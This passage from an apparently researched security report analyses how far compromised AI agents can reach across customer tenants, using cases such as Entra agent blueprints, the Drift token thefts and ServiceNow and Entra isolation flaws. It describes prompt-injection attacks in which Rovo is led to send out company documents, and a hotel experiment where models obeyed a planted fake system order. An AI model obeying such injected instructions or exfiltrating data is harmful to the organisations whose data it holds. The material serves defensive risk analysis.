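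The attack didn't depend on the two tenants belonging to related companies. The subsidiary only had to consent to the blueprint, as any customer of an outside vendor would. An attacker who controlled the pricing company's blueprint could repeat the last three steps at each of the 300 hotel groups, though the results would depend on what each group had allowed its agents to do. The demonstration shows that the route works, but not how often real agents have permissions this dangerous. Datadog didn't report any attackers using the route.

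The customer would have little warning of such an attack. Datadog Security Labs explains that a customer's tenant doesn't display the credentials of an outside vendor's blueprint. The tenant's sign-in logs show the type of credential the blueprint used, so they give no sign of a credential that an attacker has added but not yet used. The customer can't take over management of the blueprint either. According to Microsoft reference text reproduced by Graph Permissions, administrators who want to change which applications manage a multi-tenant blueprint should ask its home tenant.

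### What agents add to an older risk

Datadog Security Labs says the underlying danger is the same as with ordinary applications. Agents change how much can depend on the publisher's single credential.

| | Ordinary application | Agent blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Identities in each tenant | One service principal | One blueprint principal and up to 250 agent identities, each with an optional user account |
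| Permissions in each tenant | One set | A separate set for each identity, plus any that agents inherit from the blueprint principal |
| Where someone can add a credential | The registration, and the service principal unless an administrator has locked it | The blueprint only |

An ordinary application would have 300 service principals across the pricing company's 300 customers, while a blueprint could have up to 75,000 agent identities across them. Few publishers will come near that limit.

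The number of identities can be misleading, because a single service principal could hold all the permissions that are split across 250 agents. More identities widen the blast radius only if they add permissions. Datadog Security Labs expects that they will, since companies will create agents for new tasks and give each one the access it needs. Agents can also have user accounts, which give them access to mailboxes and Teams channels that a service principal can't have.

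Separate identities help when an attacker hijacks one agent's instructions. Suppose a hotel group uses separate agents to set prices, answer complaints and handle payroll. An injection hidden in a complaint can misuse the complaints agent's permissions but not the payroll agent's, unless one agent can get another to act for it. But if all three agents come from the same blueprint, a thief with the blueprint's credential can act as any of them.

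An agent's total permissions are harder to work out when some are inherited. An administrator can grant certain permissions to the blueprint principal, and the agents under it receive them automatically. These permissions take effect when Entra issues a token, and Datadog Security Labs notes that they aren't visible on the agent identities that inherit them. Someone who reviews only the permissions listed on an agent may therefore underestimate what it can do.

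The agent model also removes an older risk. With an ordinary application, an attacker inside a customer's tenant may be able to add a credential to the local service principal and use it to impersonate the application there. Entra doesn't accept credentials on blueprint principals or agent identities, so this attack won't work on agents, and the security of every agent depends on its blueprint instead.

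This design is easy to confuse with a separate flaw that Microsoft has fixed. ThaiCERT's *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation* (2026) describes how the role for administering agents also let its holder take over service principals unrelated to agents. The security company Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and Microsoft had fixed it in all its clouds by 9 April. Datadog's demonstration, published two months later, used the role only for its intended purpose of managing blueprints, so the fix does not prevent it.

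### Microsoft's guidance

Microsoft presents the shared blueprint as a security benefit. It says a company can approve a blueprint once and have every agent follow the same settings, and that disabling the blueprint "instantly shuts down all associated agents". Otherwise, a company with hundreds of agents would have to find and stop each one. But the same feature gives the publisher's administrators power over customers' operations. EntraDiff records a newer warning in Microsoft's instructions that disabling a multi-tenant blueprint everywhere can make agents in other tenants fail.

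Microsoft recommends that agents in production use certificates or managed identities instead of secrets, which are password-like strings that developers can easily leave in code or a configuration file. With a managed identity, Microsoft's cloud handles the credential, so there is no stored secret to steal. Microsoft also advises publishers to use different credentials for unrelated blueprints, keep test and production apart, and give each agent only the permissions it needs.

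The attacker in Datadog's scenario added a new credential rather than stealing an existing one, so Microsoft's advice to replace secrets with certificates wouldn't have stopped the attack. Its advice to limit each agent's permissions and watch the audit logs for new credentials on a blueprint is more relevant. The publisher has to watch those logs, because the change happens in its tenant. Microsoft also tells companies to block agents automatically when its risk detection flags them, but Datadog Security Labs found in July 2026 that Microsoft's documentation listed all those detections as offline.

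Datadog Security Labs suggests that customers ask for a version of the blueprint in their own tenant, so that they control its credentials. This would remove the single credential that opens every tenant, but the vendor might still be a target. If the pricing company still ran the agents on its own servers, it would need to prove its identity to each hotel group, and could end up storing 300 credentials in one place. In 2025, attackers stole customers' tokens from a vendor that stored them together.

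### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Its owner, the sales software company Salesloft, lets customers connect it to other services. Many connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their sales and support records. Each connection gave Drift OAuth tokens that let it work in that customer's account.

Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports the findings of an investigation by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. Between March and June 2025, an attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code. The attacker downloaded code from several repositories and explored the company's systems, then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens for customers' connections.

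Google threat researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thief used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The thief first counted the records of various kinds in an account, then copied them. Some of the thief's requests came through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and the tokens still worked, even though Drift's own servers connect from a known set of internet addresses.

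The researchers concluded that the thief mainly wanted credentials. After taking the data, the thief searched it for AWS access keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a service that stores companies' data. Salesloft published an example search that scanned support cases for text that looked like a secret. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm* (2025), a Google Cloud spokesperson said there "certainly were secrets that belonged to victims" in the data. Like the email that Midnight Blizzard took, such secrets can let an attacker into systems that the first credential didn't cover.

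Austin Larsen of Google told Cybersecurity Dive that his team knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though fewer may have lost data. The FBI also warned the public about the campaign and attributed it to compromised tokens for the Drift application.

How much each organisation could lose depended on what it had connected to Drift. On 9 August the thief used tokens for another Drift product, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The thief could reach only accounts specifically connected to Drift, not the rest of a company's mail. Mandiant found that the separation between Drift and Salesloft's main application had held, with no evidence of more than limited exploration there.

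Cutting off the thief took several steps:

- On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Customers had to sign in again to reconnect.
- Salesforce's *Security Advisories* record that it disabled the connection to Drift, which it announced on 27 August, and then all connections to Salesloft products as a precaution a day later.
- On 28 August Google announced that it had revoked the Drift Email tokens and disabled the connection between Drift and Google Workspace.
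- On 5 September Salesloft took Drift offline. By then it had replaced the keys that identified Drift to other services, which invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens.

Salesloft could replace those keys for everyone at once. But some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, long-lived strings that work much like passwords. Salesloft couldn't cancel those itself and had to ask each customer to do it. Drift came back online on 16 September.

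The first revocation came two days after the last Salesforce theft that Google had dated, and it couldn't recover data already stolen. Salesloft at first underestimated the scope of the breach, saying that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Two days after publishing their advisory, Larsen and colleagues told all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to the platform as potentially compromised.

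The attacker stole the tokens Drift used to act for its customers, so this was the theft of an AI agent's identity. The attacker took them from the cloud environment behind the chatbot without hijacking its language model, and a chatbot that never obeyed a malicious instruction would have lost them too. Obsidian Security's *AI Blast Radius*, a page advertising a security product, wrongly attributes more than 700 compromised organisations to an "agent hijacking". It also presents Google's count of potential victims as confirmed victims.

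As of September 2025, Salesloft hadn't explained how the attacker got into its GitHub account or why it kept customers' tokens in the AWS environment, according to CyberScoop. The second question matters for other vendors because a product that works in customers' accounts while nobody is signed in has to keep some kind of credential for those accounts.

A similar incident followed in June 2026, when Salesforce disconnected Klue Battlecards, an outside application that individual customers had installed. According to Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2026), unusual activity involving the application may have allowed unauthorized access to some customers' data through its connection to Salesforce. As with Drift the year before, Salesforce said the activity didn't stem from a vulnerability in its own platform.

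## What happens when the shared platform itself fails to separate tenants?

An agent with rights to a single hotel can expose every hotel in the service if the provider's software fails to keep them apart. In the hotel experiment, the server's check confined a hijacked agent to the hotels its account covered. But that check relies on other shared parts of the platform, such as the code that identifies callers, the servers that handle their requests, the index that agents search and the machines that run the model. A fault in any of these can let an agent reach hotels outside its permissions.

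Serious faults of this kind came to light at ServiceNow, Microsoft and Asana between June 2025 and January 2026. Outside researchers found the ServiceNow and Microsoft faults, and Asana found its own. Unlike in the Drift case, nobody has reported a theft through any of the three, so they are evidence only of how far an attacker could have gone.

### The same secret for every customer

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle IT requests and other internal work. Each customer gets its own copy, called an instance, so breaking into one shouldn't help an attacker break into another. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a SaaS security company, found that many of these instances accepted the same secret.

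The secret belonged to ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent. Customers can connect the chatbot to Slack or Microsoft Teams so that an employee can order a laptop without logging in to ServiceNow. ServiceNow then has to confirm that the messages come from an approved program and identify the employee who is typing. The program can prove that it is approved with a stored secret, and ServiceNow then links the employee to an account.

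ServiceNow's newer application for AI agents added connections that let outside agents talk to ServiceNow's agents. These connections used the same unchanging secret in every instance, and they linked a person to an account by email address alone. Anyone who had the secret and knew an employee's email address could hold a conversation as that employee, without a password or second sign-in factor. Costello assumes that ServiceNow wanted the connections to be seamless for users.

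On its own this was a fairly small problem, because an impostor could message a support worker in an administrator's name but couldn't see the reply. The AI agents made it much worse. Costello discovered that a conversation could start any active agent the impersonated employee was allowed to use, even if the customer had never made that agent available through the chatbot. ServiceNow supplied an example agent that could create records in any table, including those that hold user accounts and their roles. In Costello's demonstration, an outsider who began with an administrator's email address ended up with a new administrator account.

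The attack didn't require prompt injection. The request to create an account appeared to come from an administrator, and administrators are allowed to create accounts.

The example agent and the administrator role also had the same identifiers in every instance, so an attacker could have reused one method against any customer running an affected version. They would still have needed a suitable email address at each company and had to attack the instances one at a time, which is slower than copying a shared database, but they could have automated most of the work.

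AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed most of the instances it hosts a week later, supplied patches to customers who run their own, and removed the example agent. The public record of the flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), appeared on 12 January. According to CyberScoop, the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone exploited it before the fix. AppOmni calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found to date. A flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier reached much further, though it did not involve AI.

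### A token from one tenant that worked in the others

In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that a token from his own test tenant let him act as users in other Entra tenants, including Global Administrators (Mollema, 2025, *One Token to rule them all*). The flaw would have given him access to every Entra tenant, except probably those in Microsoft's national clouds, which have their own signing keys.

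The token was one that Microsoft's services use among themselves. When Exchange, the email service, needs to fetch something from another Microsoft service on a user's behalf, it gets an "actor token", which Entra signs and which names the tenant it comes from. Exchange then wraps the actor token in an outer token that names the user. The outer token is unsigned, so Exchange can create any number of them, for any number of users, without going back to Entra. An actor token lasts for 24 hours.

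This arrangement is safe only if the receiving service checks that the signed and unsigned parts name the same tenant. Azure AD Graph, an old interface to Entra's directories, didn't check this properly. During routine tests, Mollema changed the tenant in the unsigned part and expected a refusal. Instead, he got an error message that the user didn't exist in the other tenant. When he named a user who did exist, the interface returned that tenant's data.

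An attacker could have read staff details, security policies, application permissions and some of the recovery keys for encrypted computers. By impersonating a Global Administrator, they could also have changed any of this and reached the organisation's email, files and cloud servers. The organisation didn't need to have approved any application for the attack to work. Customers couldn't have blocked the actor tokens with their own sign-in rules, because the tokens bypass those rules, and nobody can revoke an actor token during the 24 hours it is valid.

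The flaw could also have spread from tenant to tenant. Companies often invite outside consultants into their tenants as guests, and a guest's entry contained an identifier that an attacker could have used to impersonate the same person in their home tenant. The attacker could then have done the same with that tenant's guests. Mollema estimated that an attacker could have collected within minutes what they needed to compromise most of the world's tenants. He confirmed the access by testing the individual steps in his own tenants, but he never ran the whole chain, so the speed is an estimate.

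Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by 17 July. In August it also restricted who could get actor tokens for the old interface. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Microsoft told customers they didn't need to do anything. SecurityWeek criticised this message for making a potentially global compromise sound routine.

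Microsoft's internal monitoring found no abuse, but customers could do little to confirm this, because Microsoft didn't log the issuing of the tokens and the old interface didn't log what people read through it. An attacker who changed something would usually have left an entry in the victim's audit log, with the real administrator's username beside the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange. Mollema and colleagues wrote a search that customers could run to find this unusual pairing.

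Agents with Entra identities rely on the same kind of check. An agent identity is confined to its own tenant only if every service that accepts its tokens verifies which tenant they came from. Azure AD Graph, one neglected service among many, failed to do this, and that was enough to break the separation between tenants.

### Servers and sandboxes that handle many customers

A service can also identify every caller correctly and still give one of them another's data. Providers usually run the same servers for all their customers, because separate ones would sit idle most of the time. A server may handle hundreds of requests at once, and it has to keep each request's identity, permissions and results separate in memory. Suppose a programmer stores the current hotel's number in a place that all requests share. If requests from Lisbon and Porto arrive at nearly the same time, Porto's number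 may overwrite Lisbon's before the server has queried the database, and the Lisbon receptionist gets Porto's guest records. Tests with one user at a time would not reveal this error.

Asana, which makes project management software, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could ask questions about their work through chatbots and other AI applications. According to UpGuard (2025), which quotes Asana's notice to customers, Asana discovered on 4 June that a bug could have exposed information from one organisation to MCP users in others. Asana hasn't said what the bug was, but it seems to have been there since the launch, 34 days earlier.

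TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that roughly 1,000 of more than 130,000 customers were affected. That share is under 1%, probably because few customers had started using the feature, which was new and opt-in. The exposure covered projects, tasks and similar items, within the MCP users' permissions.

Asana took the server offline, corrected the code and told potentially affected customers on 16 June. It brought the server back on 17 June. SANS's *NewsBites* adds that Asana had reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand. Lyons noted in The Register that Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error. The error could have been a mix-up in memory like the one above, a missing filter or something else.

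Asana said the exposure didn't result from a hack, and there is no sign that anyone exploited it. Even without an attacker, a customer's agent could have fetched another company's tasks while answering an ordinary question, and the person who read the answer might not have noticed. Asana seems to have considered this possible, since it asked customers to review what they had recently accessed through the server and delete anything that belonged to someone else.

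A leak in this direction also puts the other company's text into the agent's context window. If one of that company's tasks had contained a prompt injection, the agent could have followed it using its own user's permissions. An attacker could therefore use a fault in tenant separation to plant instructions as well as to collect data, although nobody has reported this at Asana.

Agents that run code give providers another boundary to maintain. A hotel's agent might write a short program to turn a month of bookings into a chart. The provider runs the program in a sandbox, an environment that should keep it away from everything else on the machine. Creating a new sandbox takes time, so a provider may reuse old ones or keep several on a single machine. Data can then cross in a few ways:

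- The provider doesn't clear a reused sandbox properly, and the next customer's program finds the previous customer's files.
- The program exploits a flaw in the sandbox and gets into the machine underneath, where other customers' programs are running.
- The sandbox contains one of the provider's own credentials, or can connect to internal systems that trust anything inside the provider's network.

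The last is the worst for tenants, because the program can reach the internal systems directly and bypass the check on hotel numbers. An attacker could start with an agent that has access to one small hotel, as long as a prompt injection can make the agent run code. Gaire and colleagues also warn that malicious material can persist between sessions through shared files, so an attacker may not need to be active at the same time as the victim.

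### Shared indexes for searching documents

Agents often need to search documents, such as a hotel's contracts or past complaints, without knowing the exact words to look for. The software usually cuts the documents into passages and converts each passage into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. When the agent asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the closest passages in an index and puts them into the model's context window.

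Giving a thousand small hotels an index each is expensive, so a provider may put all their passages into one index and label each passage with its owner. A search should then consider only passages with the right label. As with a shared database table, a developer can forget to add that condition, or attach the wrong label when adding a document.

This leak is harder to notice, though. A receptionist who sees a thousand hotels' guests will probably report it, but a search without its filter still returns only the few passages closest to the question. If the Lisbon manager's agent looks for the terms of a laundry contract, the closest match may well be Porto's contract with the same laundry. The model may then include Porto's prices in a fluent answer that doesn't show where they came from. A shared index without a working filter is also useful to an attacker, because a planted passage that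 resembles a common question could reach many tenants' agents.

Permissions inside a tenant need the same care, since a receptionist shouldn't be able to find the payroll by searching. Atlassian's assistant Rovo has to handle both these permissions and the separation between tenants. It searches Jira, where teams track tasks, Confluence, where they keep documents, and connected services such as Slack and Microsoft 365. Atlassian says Rovo always respects the user's permissions and that its tenant isolation prevents exposure across customers.

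In August 2026 the security company Varonis published *RovoBlast*, which describes an attack on Rovo in which that boundary held. An attacker could put instructions inside a link to Rovo's chat page. When a signed-in user clicked the link, Rovo carried out the instructions with that user's access and gave no warning. It could search the company's documents and then use its web research tool to send what it found to the attacker. According to Bugcrowd's bug-bounty record of the flaw, *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, the same technique also worked on data from Jira, SharePoint and Outlook.

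The attack on Rovo could reach only what the person who clicked could already read, and nobody had demonstrated a way around permissions across a whole tenant (The Hacker News, 2026). Varonis writes that Rovo has access to "essentially everything an organization stores across its connected platforms", which may be true of Rovo as a whole but not of what one click exposed. A click by a new receptionist might have exposed a few projects, and one by a senior administrator most of the company. Neither would have exposed another Atlassian customer's data unless the user also had access there.

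Even so, the demonstration extracted a private API key from Confluence, and a key like that may open systems that Rovo can't reach, as the credentials in the Drift victims' support cases could. Atlassian fixed the flaw on its own servers on 8 July 2026, a month before Varonis published its account, and the report earned a $6,000 bounty.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports a separate attack on Rovo that doesn't need a click. Instructions in content that Rovo reads as it works get it to send out Jira tickets and Confluence documents by retrieving a web address. The attack worked even when the organisation had turned off web search, and Atlassian hadn't fixed it when PromptArmor published in August 2026. It too stayed inside one tenant. Both attacks hijacked an assistant whose platform still kept customers apart, so their reach was similar to that of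 the hijacked hotel agents, even though a very large number of companies use Atlassian's products.

### Caches that save the model work

Running a language model is expensive, so providers store work they may be able to reuse. The simplest way is to keep finished answers. If two people ask what time breakfast is, the service can send the second person the stored answer without running the model again. This goes wrong when the right answer depends on who is asking. Managers in Lisbon and Porto may both ask, in the same words, how many rooms are free tonight. If Lisbon's manager asks first and the cache matches only on the question's wording, Porto's manager will get Lisbon's figure. Providers can prevent this by making the cache also match on the tenant and the user's permissions.

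Another kind of cache stores the model's intermediate calculations. A model has to process the whole prompt before it can answer, and prompts for agents often begin with the same long instructions and list of tools. The provider can store the calculations for that opening and reuse them whenever another prompt starts with identical text, so the model begins its answer sooner and needs less computing power. The provider saves the most by sharing these calculations across all its customers.

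This cache can leak information through response times, though it never gives one customer another customer's text. If an attacker sends a prompt and the answer starts unusually quickly, someone has probably recently sent a prompt with the same opening. The attacker can use this to test guesses about what other tenants have sent.

How useful the guesses are depends on how finely the cache divides the text. Suppose an attacker knows everything in a prompt up to a six-digit booking code. Testing the code as a whole could take a million guesses. If the cache matched one digit at a time, the attacker could confirm each digit before moving on to the next, and would need 60 at most. In general, for a code of $n$ digits and a cache that matches blocks of $b$ digits, the maximum is

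$$\frac{n}{b} \times 10^{b}$$

guesses, provided that $b$ divides $n$ evenly. With blocks of three digits that makes 2,000 for the booking code. Models actually divide text into tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words, and a cache may match many tokens at a time. A larger block makes guessing much harder, because the attacker has to get all of it right before the timing changes.

The attack also faces practical obstacles. A busy server may be slow for unrelated reasons, so the attacker needs repeated measurements, but the first attempt puts the attacker's own guess in the cache, and that guess will look fast from then on. The victim's text also has to be on the same servers and still in the cache. An attacker who succeeds learns fragments of recent prompts and can't change any records. But an agent's prompt contains whatever its tools have returned, so those fragments could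 include a guest's name or a price from a tenant whose database the attacker could never have opened. Keeping a separate cache for each tenant stops the leak between them, but the servers then have to process the same opening text again for every tenant.

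## How is the blast radius calculated?

An engineer can calculate a blast radius by drawing a graph of everything that gives access to something else, then following the connections from the point the attacker controls. The method is the same for a hijacked agent, a stolen secret and a fault in the platform.

### The reachability graph

The nodes of the graph are agents, credentials, tenants and data stores. An arrow runs from one node to another if control of the first gives access to the second. The hotel group's agent has an arrow to its credential, the credential has arrows to forty hotels, and each hotel has arrows to its reservations and guest records. If an attacker controls node $s$, the blast radius is

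$$B(s) = \{v : \text{a chain of arrows leads from } s \text{ to } v\}$$

To find this set, a program lists every node one arrow away from $s$, then every node one arrow away from those, and so on until it finds no new nodes. It counts each node once, even if several routes lead to it.

The blast radius includes indirect, or transitive, reach. An agent may have no right to open the payroll system, but if it can read a mailbox that contains the payroll password, payroll counts too. The rule that a hijacked agent can reach everything its credential permits covers only direct access to tenants, so it gives the minimum blast radius.

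The blast radius depends heavily on the starting node. At the pricing company, an attacker who starts from one agent identity reaches one hotel group, while one who starts from the blueprint's credential reaches all 300. Software faults, such as a tool that doesn't filter by hotel number, add unintended arrows to the graph.

Security engineers drew such graphs long before companies had agents. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2021) describes the "identity snowball attack" on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts on office networks. The attacker starts with one account, often a phishing victim's, and moves from accounts to computers to more accounts until one of those accounts controls the whole network. *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (2019) measures reach as the share of an organisation's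 machines that an attacker can get to by following users' access rights.

### What a list of permissions misses

The permissions listed for an agent supply some of the arrows, but usually not all of them.

Some agents run with the credentials of the person who built them. Obsidian Security's *AI Agent Blast Radius* (2026) calls this "maker mode" and points out that anyone who can talk to such an agent can use its creator's access. A healthcare governance professional quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) worried that people without access to patient records could get them by asking an agent built and shared by a colleague who has access. On the graph, an arrow runs from every user to the agent, and another runs from the agent to its creator's credential.

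An agent's tools may also have their own credentials, so *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) defines an agent's effective authority as everything it can cause the system to do, directly or through a tool server. The roles behind those tool servers change slowly, and companies review them "periodically, if at all".

Unused permissions are easy to overlook because they don't appear in logs. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes the authority an agent has been granted, the authority it can reach through its active credentials, and the authority it has used. If an agent is entitled to 200 tenants but has opened only 12 this year, a reviewer working from the logs would put its reach at 12, but an attacker could open all 200. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, compare such permissions to an unused credit line. Bank regulators count part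 of the unused credit as exposure because customers tend to draw on it when they are in trouble, just as an attack brings dormant permissions into use.

Permissions can also have indirect effects. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that cannot delete a backup directly may still cause its deletion if it has permission to shorten how long the system keeps backups.

The hardest arrows to find start from credentials stored in the data. *D2M* (2020), which models attacks on office networks, gives each machine a stored credential that an attacker who gets in can use to connect to other machines. Tenants' records can also give an attacker access to other systems when they contain passwords and keys, as the support cases in the Drift thefts did. These credentials don't appear in any list of the agent's permissions because nobody granted them to the agent.

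### An invented example with 200 tenants

Suppose a booking-software vendor runs one support agent for 200 tenants, each with 50,000 records, and the agent's credential covers them all. An attacker who compromises the agent can reach 200 × 50,000 records, or 10 million. If each tenant instead has its own agent, with a credential for that tenant alone, an attacker who compromises one agent can reach 50,000 records.

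The smaller figure assumes the attacker starts from one of the agents. If the vendor keeps all 200 credentials in one store and the attacker gets into it, the blast radius is 10 million again.

Now suppose four tenants have each pasted a working key into a support ticket. Each key opens that tenant's account in an outside data warehouse, which holds 2 million records that aren't in the booking system. The graph needs new arrows from tickets to keys, keys to warehouse accounts, and accounts to records.

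| Compromised agent | Records without the keys | Records with the keys |
|---|---|---|
| The shared agent | 10,000,000 | 18,000,000 |
| A separate agent for one of the 196 other tenants | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| A separate agent for one of the four tenants with keys | 50,000 | 2,050,000 |

The records exposed by 2% of the tenants increase the shared agent's blast radius by 80%, from 10 million records to 18 million. With separate agents, the average reach is now 90,000 records, but that figure is wrong for every agent. An engineer who never searched the tickets would still calculate 10 million for the shared agent and see no sign that the true number was higher.

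The keys could also give access to organisations that have never dealt with the vendor. If one key belonged to an administrator at a payroll provider with 30 other clients, the blast radius would include those 30 companies.

### Weighting by sensitivity and action

A count of records treats a room price and a passport scan as equal, and treats reading a booking the same as deleting it. One way to correct this is to multiply each store's number of records $n$ by a weight $d$ for their sensitivity and a weight $a$ for the most harmful action the attacker could take there:

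$$W(s) = \sum_{v \in B(s)} n(v) \times d(v) \times a(v)$$

The sum includes every data store in the blast radius. The action for each store has to come from the whole graph, because an attacker may find one route to it that allows only reading and another that allows deletion.

The choice of weights can change which agent scores higher. For example, one agent might be able to read 10 million records, while another can delete 500,000 equally sensitive ones. If deletion counts as ten times as bad as reading, the first agent scores twice as high as the second, but if it counts as fifty times as bad, the second scores two and a half times as high as the first.

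The weights used in a published blast radius score can change which resource ranks higher. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) rates each resource from 0 to 1 on how many people or systems it affects, how hard the damage is to undo and how sensitive the data is. With the default weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the ability to send external email scores 0.78 and a customer's personal record scores 0.72. Equal weights would reverse the order, giving email about 0.73 and the personal record about 0.77.

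Real permissions are just as hard to rank. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) analysed Microsoft's and Google's tables of what each permission allows. Microsoft rates permissions from 1 to 4, and gives a 4 both to one that opens 355 of its interface's endpoints and to one that opens 11. Counting endpoints doesn't show which is more dangerous, because the permission with 11 lets its holder create new permission grants, which would add arrows to the graph.

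Xu found two Google permissions that each let an agent read information about a project in BigQuery, a data analysis service. One covers 286 operations, 144 of which change something, while the other covers 565, of which 61 do. The choice between them depends on whether a company worries more about theft or damage. Xu compared pairs of Google permissions in which neither contained the other. In 29% of those pairs, four plausible measures of risk did not all rank the two permissions in the same order.

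Nagaraj and Lee, at the US Federal Reserve, argue that there is no defensible way to convert exposed customer records into dollars or compliance breaches. A single weighted score can still help a company decide which agent to review first. Separate counts of what the attacker could read, change and delete describe the potential harm better, and readers can apply their own weights.

### One shared agent or 200 separate ones

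The calculation so far assumes a compromise has happened. To compare designs, a company also needs to know how likely a compromise is. Suppose each of the 200 separate agents has a 1% chance of compromise in a year, and these chances are independent. The expected loss is 200 × 0.01, or 2 tenants a year. For a single shared agent with the same 1% chance, the expected loss is 0.01 × 200, which is also 2 tenants a year.

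With separate agents, the vendor would lose at least one tenant's data in about 87% of years, but would lose ten or more tenants' data only about once in 25,000 years. With the shared agent, no tenant would lose data in 99% of years, and all 200 would lose it together in the remaining 1%. The vendor would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without an incident with the shared agent, but almost no chance with separate agents. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of how much the vendor could lose.

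The average does not show the difference between the designs because it gives the same weight to 200 breaches of one tenant as to one breach of 200 tenants. A vendor may survive two small breaches a year but go out of business after one that affects every customer. Risk managers often use expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of years. In this example, it is about 6.6 tenants for the independent agents and 200 for the shared one.

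Separate agents provide this benefit only if they fail independently. Suppose half of each agent's 1% risk comes from a flaw that all 200 share, such as a weakness in the model or a bad update, and that the flaw exposes all of them when an attacker finds it.

| | Expected loss per year | Chance of a year with no loss | Chance of losing all 200 in a year | Average loss in the worst 1% of years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
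| 200 independent agents | 2 tenants | 13% | Practically zero | 6.6 tenants |
| 200 agents with a common flaw | 2 tenants | 36% | 0.5% | About 102 tenants |
| One shared agent | 2 tenants | 99% | 1% | 200 tenants |

With the common flaw, the chance of total loss is half what it is with a shared agent, even though every tenant has its own agent and credential. Adding more agents wouldn't help. Nagaraj and Lee prove, for a model of this kind, that the separate risks average out as the number of agents grows, but the risk from a common shock, such as this flaw, remains. Their proof shows how the risk changes with the number of agents, but its parameters are illustrative, and nobody has measured how much of real agents' risk is common.

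Companies sometimes estimate expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity and the blast radius. Nagaraj and Lee warn that multiplying the averages of these three factors will underestimate the harm, because an attack can raise all of them together. The attacker makes harmful actions more likely, suppresses the alarms that would limit the damage, and looks for more privileges. In their simulated example, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages.

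### When separate agents fail together

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which covers the problem from an insurer's perspective, distinguishes three ways losses can accumulate. A single point of failure is something many customers depend on, such as the shared agent. Correlated losses occur when one outside trigger hits many separate deployments. Systemic losses come from interactions between agents.

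Losses are likely to be correlated among agents that run the same model and code. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that one adversarial prompt can trigger all of them at once. In the hotel experiment, GPT-5.4 mini always obeyed the fake system order, so an attacker who found that it worked on one tenant's agent could expect it to work on the next. But Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the guest's note only half the time, so copies of a model don't always respond alike.

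To exploit a weakness that the agents share, an attacker also has to get the text in front of each one. A note in a booking reaches only the agent of the hotel that took the booking, but the same note in a tool description that all 200 agents load would reach all of them. Agents are closest to independent when they share neither the weakness nor the route to it, so a common tool supplier or update system can matter as much as a common model.

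Using different models may help less than it seems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a test by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents, running 23 different models, wrote 48 programs to the same specification. The programs failed in substantially overlapping ways. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of agents in financial markets, found that the failures of two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than those of two weak models from the same company. Neither result is about prompt injection, and it is unclear how far they apply to it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the more general point that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways.

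Agents that can message one another add systemic losses. In the model that Nagaraj and Lee use, the spread depends on how many other agents each compromised agent compromises on average. If the number is below one, an outbreak dies out. If it is 1.5, an outbreak that takes hold spreads to about 58% of the agents. Dividing the agents into ten isolated groups cuts this to about 6% of all agents, provided the attacker starts in only one group. These percentages hold for very large numbers of agents and are only a rough guide for 200.

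### What published measures leave out

Several published measures are averages, so they have the weakness that the 200 agents illustrate. Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, propose a score for a whole system of credentials. For every point $x$ that an attacker could compromise, they multiply the probability of compromise $p(x)$ by the total importance $w$ of everything reachable from it, then add up the results:

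$$\sum_{x} p(x) \sum_{v \in B(x)} w(v)$$

With each tenant's importance set to 1, this score is 2 for the shared agent and 2 for the 200 separate agents together, so a company that minimised it would have no reason to prefer either design. Taipale and Lainio measure the worst single compromise separately, and that measure distinguishes them, at 200 for the shared agent and 1 for the separate ones. Their model deals well with an important problem in federated systems. Services on both sides of a boundary may accept credentials from one issuer, so a compromise of the issuer crosses the boundary. But the model takes the probabilities as given and excludes software supply chain compromises.

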